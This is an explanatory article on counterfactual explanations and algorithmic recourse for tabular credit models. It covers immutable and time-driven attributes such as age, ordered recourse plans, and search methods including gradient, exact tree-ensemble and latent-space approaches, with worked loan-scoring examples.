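# Counterfactual trajectories for tabular models and the problem of attributes that cannot change

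## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when is it a trajectory?

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs to a predictive model would have to differ for the model to give another result. In the usual example, a model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved it if the same applicant had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people affected, without requiring them to understand the software. David Martens and Foster Provost had earlier applied a similar idea to document classification, removing words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages as adult content.

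Lending models work on tabular data, in which each row describes one person and each column holds one feature, such as income or age. A tabular predictor takes a row and returns a number, often a score or an estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves applicants whose numbers fall on one side of a threshold and refuses the rest. A counterfactual search looks for rows close to the applicant's own that would be approved.

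### A loan applicant

An invented model with four features is enough to show most of the difficulties. The lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0, where income is in thousands and

$$\text{score} = 0.05(\text{income}-30) + 0.04(\text{age}-40) + 0.20(\text{account years}-2) - 0.5(\text{open loans}-1).$$

The applicant is 24, earns 30 thousand a year, has held an account for 1 year and has 2 open loans. These actual values form a row called the *factual*, where every search for an explanation starts. Its score is −1.34, so the lender refuses the application. A *counterfactual* is a changed row for which the model gives the target outcome, here approval. The table lists how much each feature contributes to the score and how much that feature alone would have to change to bring the score to 0.

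| Feature | Applicant's value | Term in the score | Change that suffices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 0.00 | up 26.8, to 56.8 |
| Age | 24 | −0.64 | up 33.5, to 57.5 |
| Account years | 1 | −0.20 | up 6.7, to 7.7 |
| Open loans | 2 | −0.50 | none (closing both adds only 1.0) |

The income answer and the age answer are equally valid statements about the model. Changing the age to 57.5 and leaving the other three entries alone gives a score of exactly 0. The age answer is useless as advice, because the applicant cannot choose to be older, but it does show how the model treats age. A 24-year-old scores 0.64 points lower than an otherwise identical 40-year-old, and would need 12.8 thousand of extra income to close the gap.

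Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, make the same point with a bank whose model favors the young. Advice to "grow younger" reveals an age bias but gives older clients nothing they can act on. Wachter and colleagues found an example in real data when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two Black students, the changes were a higher exam score and being white. No student can follow that advice, but it shows that the model's treatment of those two depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because any one counterfactual shows only some of the features the decision depends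 on.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

Many different rows would get this applicant approved, so a method needs criteria for choosing among them. In the simplest definition, as in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), a counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) give formulas for a fuller set of criteria in their paper on the *counterfactuals* software package.

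*Validity* is whether the model gives the target outcome for the counterfactual. A row that scores −0.1 on the loan model fails.

*Proximity* is how small the changes are. Dandl and colleagues use the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by that feature's range in the data, counts any changed category as 1, and averages over all the features.

*Sparsity* is how few features change. Each workable answer in the table changes one.

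*Plausibility* is how well the counterfactual fits the data on real people. One measure is the counterfactual's distance from the most similar rows in the training data.

*Actionability* is whether the person could make the changes by their own actions. A counterfactual that alters someone's country of birth is not actionable.

These criteria partly conflict. Closeness works against validity because a row very close to the factual tends to get a similar prediction. Altmeyer and colleagues also found a trade-off between cost and plausibility when they compared several methods.

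The age answer passes every test except actionability. It is valid, changes only one feature and is plausible, since a bank could easily have a 57-year-old customer with an income of 30 thousand, a year-old account and two loans. It can also be nearer than the income answer, depending on the ranges in the data. If incomes span 100 thousand and ages span 60 years, the income answer lies at a Gower distance of 0.067 and the age answer at 0.140. If incomes span only 40 thousand, the income answer lies at 0.168, so the age answer is nearer. A *generator*, the algorithm that proposes counterfactuals, will therefore return the age answer whenever it is nearer, unless somebody forbids it. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) separates feasibility from plausibility by their ordinary meanings: a feasible change is one that a person can make, and a plausible row is one that could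 be true.

### Feature attribution

Most refused applicants who receive an automated explanation in the United States get a list of the features that mattered most rather than a counterfactual explanation. Lenders typically produce this list with feature attribution methods, which assign each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. The two best-known are SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictor's behavior near one row.

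The loan model has a linear score, so if its features are treated as independent, SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average. If the average applicant earns 30 thousand, is 40, has a two-year-old account and has one loan, the attributions are the terms in the table: −0.64 for age, −0.50 for loans, −0.20 for the account and 0 for income. Age has the largest attribution and income has none, although a raise is the only single step the applicant could take that would win approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows more generally that, for a broad class of methods, a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive one does not imply that raising the feature raises the output.

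Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such lists fail people who want a different decision. They trained a logistic regression on 5,842 home-equity credit records, gave each refused applicant the four features with the highest attributions, and checked whether changing any one of them alone could lead to approval. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, none could. Even a perfect list would have failed 59.0% of the refused applicants, because only 41.0% had any single-feature change that could lead to approval.

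*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes counterfactuals as explaining a decision and importance scores as explaining a predicted score. Importance scores are useful for understanding why a predicted score is low, but they are a poor guide to what would change the outcome.

### True of the model, not of the world

A counterfactual can accurately explain a model's prediction even if the model is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues compare a prediction to a belief. If somebody trusts an acquaintance only because the acquaintance is a Capricorn, they would not trust that person with a different star sign. This explains the belief whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. Their definition of a counterfactual explanation therefore holds all other variables constant and requires no knowledge of causes. They defended this as a practical choice because accurate causal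 models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and a person who only wants to check a file for errors does not need one.

When one variable changes in the real world, others usually change too. The account answer in the table makes the account 6.7 years older but leaves the applicant at 24. Karimi and colleagues give an example in which the connection between variables helps the applicant. Their model approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and the applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If the balance stays constant, the salary has to rise to $100,000. But if people in the example save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval. The counterfactual that held the balance constant was valid, but its raise was two and a half times as large as necessary.

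Ignoring a connection between features can also make the advice useless. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because the model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 meters of elevation, and this cooling may cancel the predicted gain.

For this reason Dandl and colleagues consider counterfactuals without causal knowledge generally unsuitable for *algorithmic recourse*, a set of actions that a person can take to obtain a better decision from a model. They note that income rises through other changes, such as a new position or more experience, and that more experience comes with a higher age. A counterfactual without causal knowledge may still suggest a direction for change.

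People who read counterfactuals do not easily separate what would change a model's prediction from what would change the real outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third group also read a counterfactual for each of nine features, some of them implausible ways to raise a salary. One stated that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. People who read the counterfactuals recommended the corresponding actions more strongly than either other group did, yet they rated the features as no better predictors of salary than the group that had seen only the prediction did. So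 the counterfactuals had changed beliefs about causes specifically. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. Both experiments relied on slider ratings about an imaginary friend, and a refused applicant with money at stake might read more or less carefully.

### Search route, ordered list, dated plan

A counterfactual by itself specifies only an end state. Most methods return only that state. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) observes that they therefore treat recourse as an instantaneous, one-step process. A *trajectory* is an ordered series of states leading from the factual to a counterfactual. Here is one for the loan applicant.

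| State | Income | Age | Account years | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30 | 24 | 1 | 2 | −1.34 |
| One loan closed | 30 | 24 | 1 | 1 | −0.84 |
| Both loans closed | 30 | 24 | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Income raised by 6.8 | 36.8 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Researchers use the word "trajectory" inconsistently. In *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026), a counterfactual's trajectory is the minimum set of input changes that flips the prediction, with no order and no intermediate states. When there are intermediate states, "path" or "trajectory" may mean a computation, a sequence of changes, or a period of someone's life.

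A trajectory can be the route that a generator takes through the space of possible rows as it computes a counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues plot what they call a counterfactual path, in which the algorithm starts at the factual and adjusts the features a little at a time until the model is confident enough of the target class. The intermediate points are only steps in the calculation. For example, a search that climbs the gradient of the loan score on the raw feature values passes, halfway to the threshold, through a row with 0.86 open loans. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) likewise follows a "counterfactual trajectory" from T = 0 to T = 1, where T measures progress through a generative model's transformation of the row, not time. Several classifiers vote on the row at five values of T. They mostly agree near both ends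 and split in the middle, which helps a developer see where the decision boundary is unstable but is of no use to an applicant.

An ordered list of changes is meant for a person to follow. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (Naumann and Ntoutsi, 2021) defines a sequential counterfactual as an ordered sequence of valid actions, each with its new value, that leads to the counterfactual. In its example, a person who wants a higher salary can take a bachelor's degree, move to the United States and become a developer, in that order, at a total cost of 22.5 invented units. Moving first, then changing job and studying last leads to the same final row but has a total cost of 27.5, because tuition is more expensive after the move and the job is harder to get without the degree. A list can also include detours that comparing the two end points would not reveal. In a longer version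 of the example, the person cuts their working hours to study and restores them afterwards.

Some methods produce a sequence that looks like such a list but is not one. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) builds each counterfactual with a model that repeatedly picks a feature and gives it a new value, and that also chooses when to stop. The paper calls the resulting series of states a trajectory, and it fits the definition above. But the reward depends only on the original row, the target and the final row, so the order of the changes is not advice. The method also lets no feature change twice, which rules out the student's detour through shorter hours.

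A plan with dates must also account for changes that happen while the person carries it out. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant, Alice, who is advised to get a degree. If she enrolls now, the degree won't affect her application until years later, when incomes, prices and other applicants may all have changed. In their simulations, recommendations failed more often when the trend in the data was stronger, even when the method allowed for uncertainty about the person's features. They kept the classifier fixed, so these failures came only from changes in the population. A lender that also retrained its model would add another source of failure. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, cite work on applicants who complete only part of a recommended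 change and then need new advice based on their current position.

Adding dates changes even the small plan in the table. Suppose each loan takes a year to pay off. When the second loan closes, the applicant is 26, the account is 3 years old, and the score is 0.14 without a raise.

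## Why can nobody act on age, and which other attributes are like it?

The applicant who paid off two loans in two years also went from 24 to 26, although no step in the plan concerned age. A person's age depends only on their date of birth and today's date, and they control neither. They can only wait, which also increases the age of the account, the time in the job and anything else the lender counts in years. Age is therefore a *time-driven attribute*, one that changes as time passes and not by choice.

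An *immutable attribute* is any feature whose value a recommendation may not change. Developers apply this label both to age and to features that behave quite differently. The table sorts these attributes by what a person can do about them.

| Kind of feature | Example | How the value can change |
|---|---|---|
| Never changing | Place of birth | It cannot |
| Time-driven | Age | By one year every year, for everyone |
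| One-way | Having a degree | From no to yes, never back |
| Changeable only through other features | Credit score | When debts or payments change |
| Historical | Ever having defaulted | From no to yes, after which it stays |
| Changeable, but not fairly asked for | Marital status | By a decision that is none of the lender's business |

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) draws several of these distinctions. It calls "age at least 50" immutable and "has a PhD" conditionally immutable, because the latter can change from false to true but not back. It says being married "should not be considered actionable", which is a judgment about what to ask of people rather than what they can do.

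Their formal definition gives each feature $j$ a set $A_j(x)$ of permitted changes for a person with features $x$. The feature is immutable if $A_j(x)=\{0\}$, meaning no change is permitted, and conditionally immutable if this holds for some people but not for others. Once a developer has written $\{0\}$ for marital status, the software handles it exactly as it handles age, and the reason for the restriction is lost. The definition also leaves out changes that happen with time, such as a 49-year-old meeting the condition "age at least 50" within a year without doing anything.

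One-way rules can also mix facts with policy. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating recourse, restricts some features to a permitted range. For example, education may not fall and debt may not rise. The education rule reflects a fact, because people can't lose education they already have. People can take on more debt, so the debt rule reflects what the designers are willing to recommend.

### Credit scores and old defaults

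People can raise their credit score by paying off debts, but they cannot set it directly. Karimi and colleagues use this example to separate two properties that earlier work had treated as one. A feature is mutable if its value can change, and actionable if the person can change it directly. A credit score is therefore mutable but not actionable, while race is neither. The two properties coincide only when features are independent of each other.

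The distinction affects which other features a generator must leave unchanged. To keep an attribute immutable, Karimi and colleagues also forbid action on everything that causes it, since changing a cause would change the attribute. In their example, holding race fixed means holding birthplace fixed as well. For a feature that is mutable but not actionable, they forbid only direct action. Labelling a credit score "immutable" under their scheme would therefore be a serious mistake. It would also forbid action on salary and savings, because both affect the score, and the applicant would lose the most useful advice available.

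Whether a historical feature is permanent often depends on how the column is defined. Ustun and colleagues audited credit models trained on 30,000 people and found that some left certain applicants with no route to approval. They traced this to a column recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, and suggested replacing it with one that records a recent default. The person still can't undo the default, but the new column will clear with time, so the change turns a historical attribute into a time-driven one.

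The same authors were less strict in another experiment, on a public set of borrower records called Give Me Some Credit, where they treated every feature as actionable except age and number of dependents. The resulting advice for one 28-year-old included reducing the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from 1 to 0, which would require changing the past. It also included raising the number made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1, which would mean falling further behind. *ElliCE* avoids both by treating historical records as immutable.

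### "Age can only increase"

The common remedy for advice to grow younger is a rule that age can only increase. Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, present a system that finds counterfactuals fast enough for interactive use and lets an analyst write such rules. With a prime marking the counterfactual value, their example reads:

$$\text{gender}'=\text{gender},\qquad \text{age}'\ge\text{age},$$

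$$\text{if education}'>\text{education, then age}'>\text{age}+4.$$

Altmeyer and colleagues' software package for the Julia programming language also lets the user choose whether a feature can move in both directions (the default), only up, only down, or not at all. Their example of "only up" is age, and their example of "only down" is the time left until a deadline.

These rules exclude counterfactuals that make the applicant younger, but not ones that make the applicant much older. The 24-year-old's counterfactual at age 57.5 satisfies $\text{age}'\ge 24$, so a generator can still return it. The education rule in *GeCo* doesn't prevent this, because it requires age to rise with a degree but still allows it to rise without one.

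This happens with real data. Altmeyer and colleagues generated counterfactuals for ten people whom a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset would refuse. Their only constraint was that age could not decrease, and the generator recommended a higher income and a higher age for most of the ten. Karimi and colleagues, working with German credit records, labelled age "actionable but can only increase". For a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38. Their method recommended that he be 33 and take $800 less credit, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They report that this takes 42% less effort, but their calculation counts a year of ageing as effort, just as it counts a change in the loan.

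An "only increase" constraint captures the direction of ageing, but not that age rises at a fixed rate whatever the person does, or that other time-driven features rise with it. If the loan applicant only waited, the score would rise by 0.24 a year, 0.04 from age and 0.20 from the account, and would reach the threshold after about 5.6 years. The counterfactual that changes age alone implies a wait of 33.5 years.

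Waiting can still be sensible advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If the raise would take six months of especially hard work, the applicant may as well wait. But a recommendation to wait should include a length of time, and every feature that changes with time should move by that amount. Freezing age at its current value prevents advice to grow older, but it also treats a plan that takes years as if it took no time.

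### Plausible is not the same as achievable

Altmeyer and colleagues comment that a recommendation of higher income and higher age "seems plausible", since both usually go with creditworthiness. They are right that such people exist, but a particular applicant may be unable to become one of them. *GeCo* therefore sets two separate conditions on a counterfactual $x'$:

$$x'\in\mathcal{P}\quad\text{and}\quad x'\in\mathcal{F}(x),$$

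where $\mathcal{P}$ contains the plausible rows and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains the rows that are feasible starting from $x$. Only the second set depends on who is asking. A 57-year-old customer with a modest income is equally plausible whether the applicant is 24 or 56, but only the older applicant will be 57 soon.

A change can also be achievable without being plausible. A 24-year-old might find a job that pays 56.8 thousand even if the bank has hardly any customers of that age with that income.

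### The developer chooses the label

Datasets don't mark which columns are immutable, and studies that use the same data hold different ones fixed. A popular test case is Adult, a set of US census records from which models predict whether somebody has a high income. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) fixes age, race and sex on Adult, and acknowledges that "other reasonable choices are possible". *PACE* (2026) uses only five of the features and fixes age and sex. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) fixes race and gender but lets age change. In an example from *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the counterfactual for a 33-year-old man keeps his age and gender but changes his occupation from blue-collar to white-collar, his marital status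 from divorced to married, and his race from White to Other.

The choice of which attributes to fix can change the results. When Zhang and colleagues fixed race and gender on the Adult dataset, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99% to 83% for their own method and from 76% to 48% for the original method of Wachter and colleagues. Also fixing age would probably lower these figures further, so validity scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare unless the studies fix the same columns.

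Developers can also agree on a label for different reasons. On a set of lending records, Zhang and colleagues fix the interest rate because they consider it "unfair to ask" an applicant to change it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which studies mortgages, fixes the interest rate because the lender sets it. The paper also fixes the purpose of the loan and the number of units in the property, although a buyer could look for a different property. If an applicant can negotiate the rate, the argument that the lender sets it is weaker, but the applicant might still think it unfair for approval to depend on the negotiation.

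The mortgage paper treats the credit score as something the applicant can change, since paying on time improves it. Karimi and colleagues agree that a person's other actions can change the score, but they don't count the score itself as something the person acts on. Their version is safer for advice, because "raise your score by 40 points" leaves out how to do it.

Schleich and colleagues say that such constraints come from laws, social norms and the needs of the application, and that they may change over time. That seems the right way to think about marital status. Nobody can tell from the data whether a lender may recommend marriage, so somebody has to decide and should record why.

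### Features are not actions

Barocas and colleagues describe a problem that remains even when features are labelled carefully. A recommendation names a feature, but people carry out actions, which often don't correspond to single features. Someone told to increase their income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Suppose the lender also considers length of employment. A new job may bring the recommended income and still lead to a refusal, because it resets the time in the job to zero. Waiting for a raise lengthens that time, so a smaller increase in income may be enough. If the explanation never mentions length of employment, the applicant has no reason to suspect that changing jobs could hurt the application.

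The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person. Nobody can act on age or race, but a parent with a new baby may be unable to take on extra hours that a colleague could manage easily. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's private lives to respect their choices.

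One reply is to let people state their own limits. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, start with the features that anyone may act on and ask each person, before generating any advice, which of these they cannot change. The answers become hard constraints on the generator. People can also rank or score the remaining features by difficulty, and these soft constraints penalize harder changes without forbidding them. This is much less intrusive than collecting data about people's lives, because someone can rule out a change of income without explaining why.

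Hard constraints reduce the share of people who can get a valid recommendation. Budde and colleagues tested this on partly synthetic loan data in which everyone could change their income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. They drew each person's constraints at random. Their exact solver was given the causal equations behind the data and accepted only plausible results. It found a valid recommendation for the following shares of people.

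| Features the person can act on | Share with a valid recommendation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

A faster solver based on neural networks still found valid recommendations for 83.6% of people with one available feature, but only 25.8% of its counterfactuals met the plausibility criterion. Rankings were less restrictive and left the exact solver's validity at 95.9%, but between 39% and 49% of people still received a recommendation involving the features they least wanted to change. Such a recommendation would be useless to someone who ranked a feature last because they could not change it.

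Personal constraints can also depend on attributes that nobody can change. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so that it had no effect on income or any other feature, but made it influence which two features a person could act on. The recommendations then differed between racial groups in plausibility and in the effort they required. An audit based on the same options for everyone would have missed these differences.

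All of these constraints and preferences were simulated, so the experiments measure how much the answers would worsen the results, not whether people can give them. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state every relevant limit in advance. They also discuss showing several counterfactuals and letting the applicant choose, but each additional one reveals more of a model that the lender may want to keep secret. Asking about features also doesn't resolve the original mismatch between features and actions, because applicants can say that they can raise their income without saying whether they would change jobs to do it.

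## How does a generator find the features to change?

A generator takes one row and a target outcome and finds which features to change and by how much. With more than a handful of features it can't try every combination of changes, so generators differ mainly in which combinations they try. They also differ in how much access they need to the model, which matters if a lender bought its scoring software and can see only the decisions.

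| Approach | Where it looks | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Any combination of feature values | How the score responds to small changes |
| Exact search | Every region that the model treats differently | The model's complete structure |
| Search from similar cases | Mixtures of the factual and a real approved row | Predictions, plus the training data |
| Latent search | Rows that a second, trained model can produce | Small-change responses or predictions, depending on the method |
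| One-pass generation | Whatever a trained network has learned to output | Predictions for training, and few or none afterwards |

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a minimization with two terms:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the factual, $x'$ the candidate, $f$ the model's score and $y'$ the target score. The first term penalizes missing the target, the distance $d$ penalizes moving away from $x$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The generator finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then repeatedly raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. It solves for $x'$ by following the gradient, which is how much the objective changes with a small change in each feature. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural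 networks. They started it from several random rows because a gradient search can get stuck at a row that is better than everything nearby but worse than one further away.

Changes in money, years and loans must be put on a common scale before they can be added into one distance. Suppose the typical spreads among customers are 12 thousand in income, 10 years of age, 3 account years and 1 loan. Dividing each change to the loan applicant's features by that feature's spread, squaring the results and adding them gives a squared Euclidean distance. The table shows the best candidate for several values of $\lambda$ when the target score is 0.

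| $\lambda$ | Income (thousands) | Age | Account years | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5 | +2.5 | +1.1 | −0.31 | −0.63 |
| 10 | +7.8 | +4.4 | +2.0 | −0.54 | −0.11 |
| 100 | +8.5 | +4.7 | +2.1 | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| Limit | +8.5 | +4.7 | +2.1 | −0.59 | 0.00 |

The last row is the nearest counterfactual. One spread of income adds 0.6 to the score, one of age 0.4, one of account years 0.6, and one loan fewer 0.5. The shortest route changes each feature in proportion to these numbers, and its length is

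$$\frac{1.34}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2+0.6^2+0.5^2}}=1.26.$$

For any finite $\lambda$, the score stays slightly below 0 and the lender would still refuse, so a developer has to set the target score slightly above the threshold.

The answer is mathematically correct, but nobody could carry it out, because the applicant ages 4.7 years while the account ages only 2.1. If the applicant waited 4.7 years, both features would rise by that amount and add 1.14 to the score. A raise of about 4 thousand would then be enough, with both loans still open. The counterfactual also leaves 1.4 open loans, although loans come in whole numbers.

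Wachter and colleagues met the same problem in their law-school example, where the dataset coded race as 0 or 1 and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then kept the nearer result. Fixing the number of open loans in the same way rules out fractions of a loan. With two, one or no loans left open, the nearest approved rows lie at distances of 1.43, 1.34 and 2.03. The nearest of the three closes one loan and adds 6.9 thousand of income, 3.8 years of age and 1.7 account years, although age and account years should rise by the same amount. The number of runs also doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten such features would require 1,024 runs.

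The choice of distance strongly affects the answer. Without scaling, a year of age counts the same as a thousand pounds or a whole loan. The nearest row for the applicant then has a raise of only £228 and −0.28 open loans. In the law-school data, unscaled distance produced grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because a one-point change in grades counted the same as one point on the entrance exam. Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up absolute changes instead of squares, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. This distance favors sparse answers, which change few features, and it left the grade averages of all five students unchanged.

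Measuring distance by adding up absolute changes also makes the loan counterfactual sparse. With the same spreads as before, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature that adds most to the score per spread. Income and account years tie at 0.6, so a raise of 26.8 thousand and 6.7 more account years are equally near, at a distance of 2.23. An arbitrary detail of the software determines which one the applicant hears about.

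### Proving that nothing is nearer

Gradient search doesn't suit tree ensembles, which are among the most successful models for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40 thousand, and an ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. The ensemble's score stays flat until a feature crosses one of the thresholds and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the features.

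Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, argue that heuristic searches can miss the nearest counterfactual and return different answers for the same person depending on where the search starts. Their method, OCEAN, translates the whole ensemble into equations and inequalities for a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles both whole-number and continuous variables. Some variables record whether the counterfactual goes left or right at each level of each tree, and others record its feature values. Constraints keep the feature values consistent with these branches and require the target outcome to have the highest total score. The solver minimizes the distance from the original row, ruling out possibilities until it has proved that no closer counterfactual exists.

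*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPCF, which uses constraint programming instead. Suppose the trees split income only at 25, 40 and 60 thousand. The ensemble can't distinguish 41 thousand from 59 thousand, so CPCF only has to choose among four income intervals. An applicant who earns 30 thousand would need a raise of just over 10 thousand to reach the next interval. The solver picks one interval per feature and one leaf per tree, ruling out incompatible choices as it searches.

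Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF with OCEAN and two methods based on logical satisfiability, MACE and MaxSAT. They used ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, running 2,500 searches per kind with a limit of 15 minutes each. MaxSAT was best for forests in which each tree casts one vote, while CPCF was best when trees contribute numerical scores, as in many random forests and in XGBoost, a popular boosted ensemble. On forests of 100 trees with numerical scores, CPCF's median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of that difference came from CPCF's faster problem setup, and the two methods' solving times were very similar.

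An exact search needs complete access to the trees, but it lets a developer add a rule as one more constraint. Fixing age, for example, takes a single equality. Khouna and colleagues set no such rules for individual datasets in their benchmark, so the times don't measure how fixed attributes affect the search.

A proven minimum also doesn't guarantee that the row resembles a real person. Khouna and colleagues checked this with an isolation forest, a model that flags outliers. On German credit records, 68% of CPCF's nearest counterfactuals passed the check. Making the check a constraint raised the share to 100% but increased the median time from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds. Without the constraint, 72% of OCEAN's counterfactuals passed. Both methods minimize the same distance, so the shares probably differ because several rows were equally near, as with the raise and the older account, and the methods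 returned different ones.

### Starting from an approved customer

A generator can avoid much of this search by starting from someone the model already approves. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, returns the nearest training row with a different prediction. That row describes a real case, so it is plausible, but it may differ from the applicant in almost every feature. Showing it to the applicant would also reveal another customer's record.

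*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) finds the customer nearest to the applicant among those whom the model approves and who repaid. It then copies that customer's values into the applicant's row one at a time, choosing the feature with the highest reward at each step, and stops when the model approves the modified row.

Suppose the nearest such customer earns 42 thousand, is 41, and has a 3-year-old account and 1 open loan. If the reward is the gain in score, the search runs as follows.

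| Step | Value copied | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | None | −1.34 |
| 1 | Age 41 | 0.68 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Income 42 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| 3 | One open loan | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The result is a 41-year-old applicant with a one-year-old account. Every value comes from a real person, but the applicant has aged 17 years without the account getting any older.

Rewarding the gain in score keeps the number of changes small. Brughmans and colleagues also offer a version that rewards gain per unit of distance and one that takes plausibility into account. The plausibility version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row and tries to rebuild it, and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of an unusual row. As Dandl and colleagues describe the procedure, it checks only the candidate with the highest reward in each round, so the distance and plausibility versions can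 miss a candidate that the model would already approve.

The method needs only the model's scores, and it always finds an answer because, in the worst case, it copies every feature and ends at the approved customer's own row. That guarantee holds only if every differing feature, including age, can be copied. Brughmans and colleagues ran ten algorithms on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing 160,000 explanations. They found that more plausible counterfactuals tended to be further away or to change more features.

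### Searching in compressed space

An autoencoder can also guide the search. Its encoder turns a row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into a row. After training on rows from real customers, the decoder tends to produce similar rows. A generator can therefore change the code and let the decoder adjust several related features together.

REVISE, from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, begins with the problem

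$$\min_{x'}\ c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=1,\quad p(x')>\gamma,$$

where $c$ is the distance, an output of 1 means approval, and $p(x')$ is how common such a row is in the population. Because $p$ is hard to calculate, REVISE relies on the decoder to stay among common rows. It encodes the factual, takes gradient steps on the code, and decodes after each step until the prediction changes. This requires a model with usable gradients.

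On records of credit-card clients, REVISE changed a median of 9 features. The integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues changed 2, but the changes could be extreme. For one client it raised the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010, whereas REVISE spread smaller changes over seven features. The decoder doesn't guarantee a coherent row, though. With a neural network as the model, REVISE gave the same client a most recent bill of 2,060, which is more than the 1,549 it gave as the largest bill over the last six months. REVISE also doesn't order its changes, so a person given all nine would have to work out where to start.

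C-CHVAE (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019, *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*) doesn't use gradients. It samples codes at random near the factual's code, decodes them and runs the model on the results. If none succeeds, it widens the search. The encoder and decoder both receive the immutable attributes as extra inputs, so the decoder generates values only for the other features. If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, the method reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. Most other generators return a strange row or fail in this situation.

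On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of three competitors, by up to 20 percentage points on one of them. But they were harder to reach by Pawelczyk and colleagues' measure, which is how far a person would have to move through the population's ranking on each feature. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that C-CHVAE fails on some tasks where changeable and immutable features are closely related.

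Gradient methods handle categorical features poorly, even in latent space. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so an occupation feature with three categories might be (1, 0, 0). A small gradient step could turn it into (0.8, 0.2, 0). Many generators then round to the nearest real category, which restores (1, 0, 0) and undoes the step. This rounding doesn't affect numerical features, so the search ends up changing those instead.

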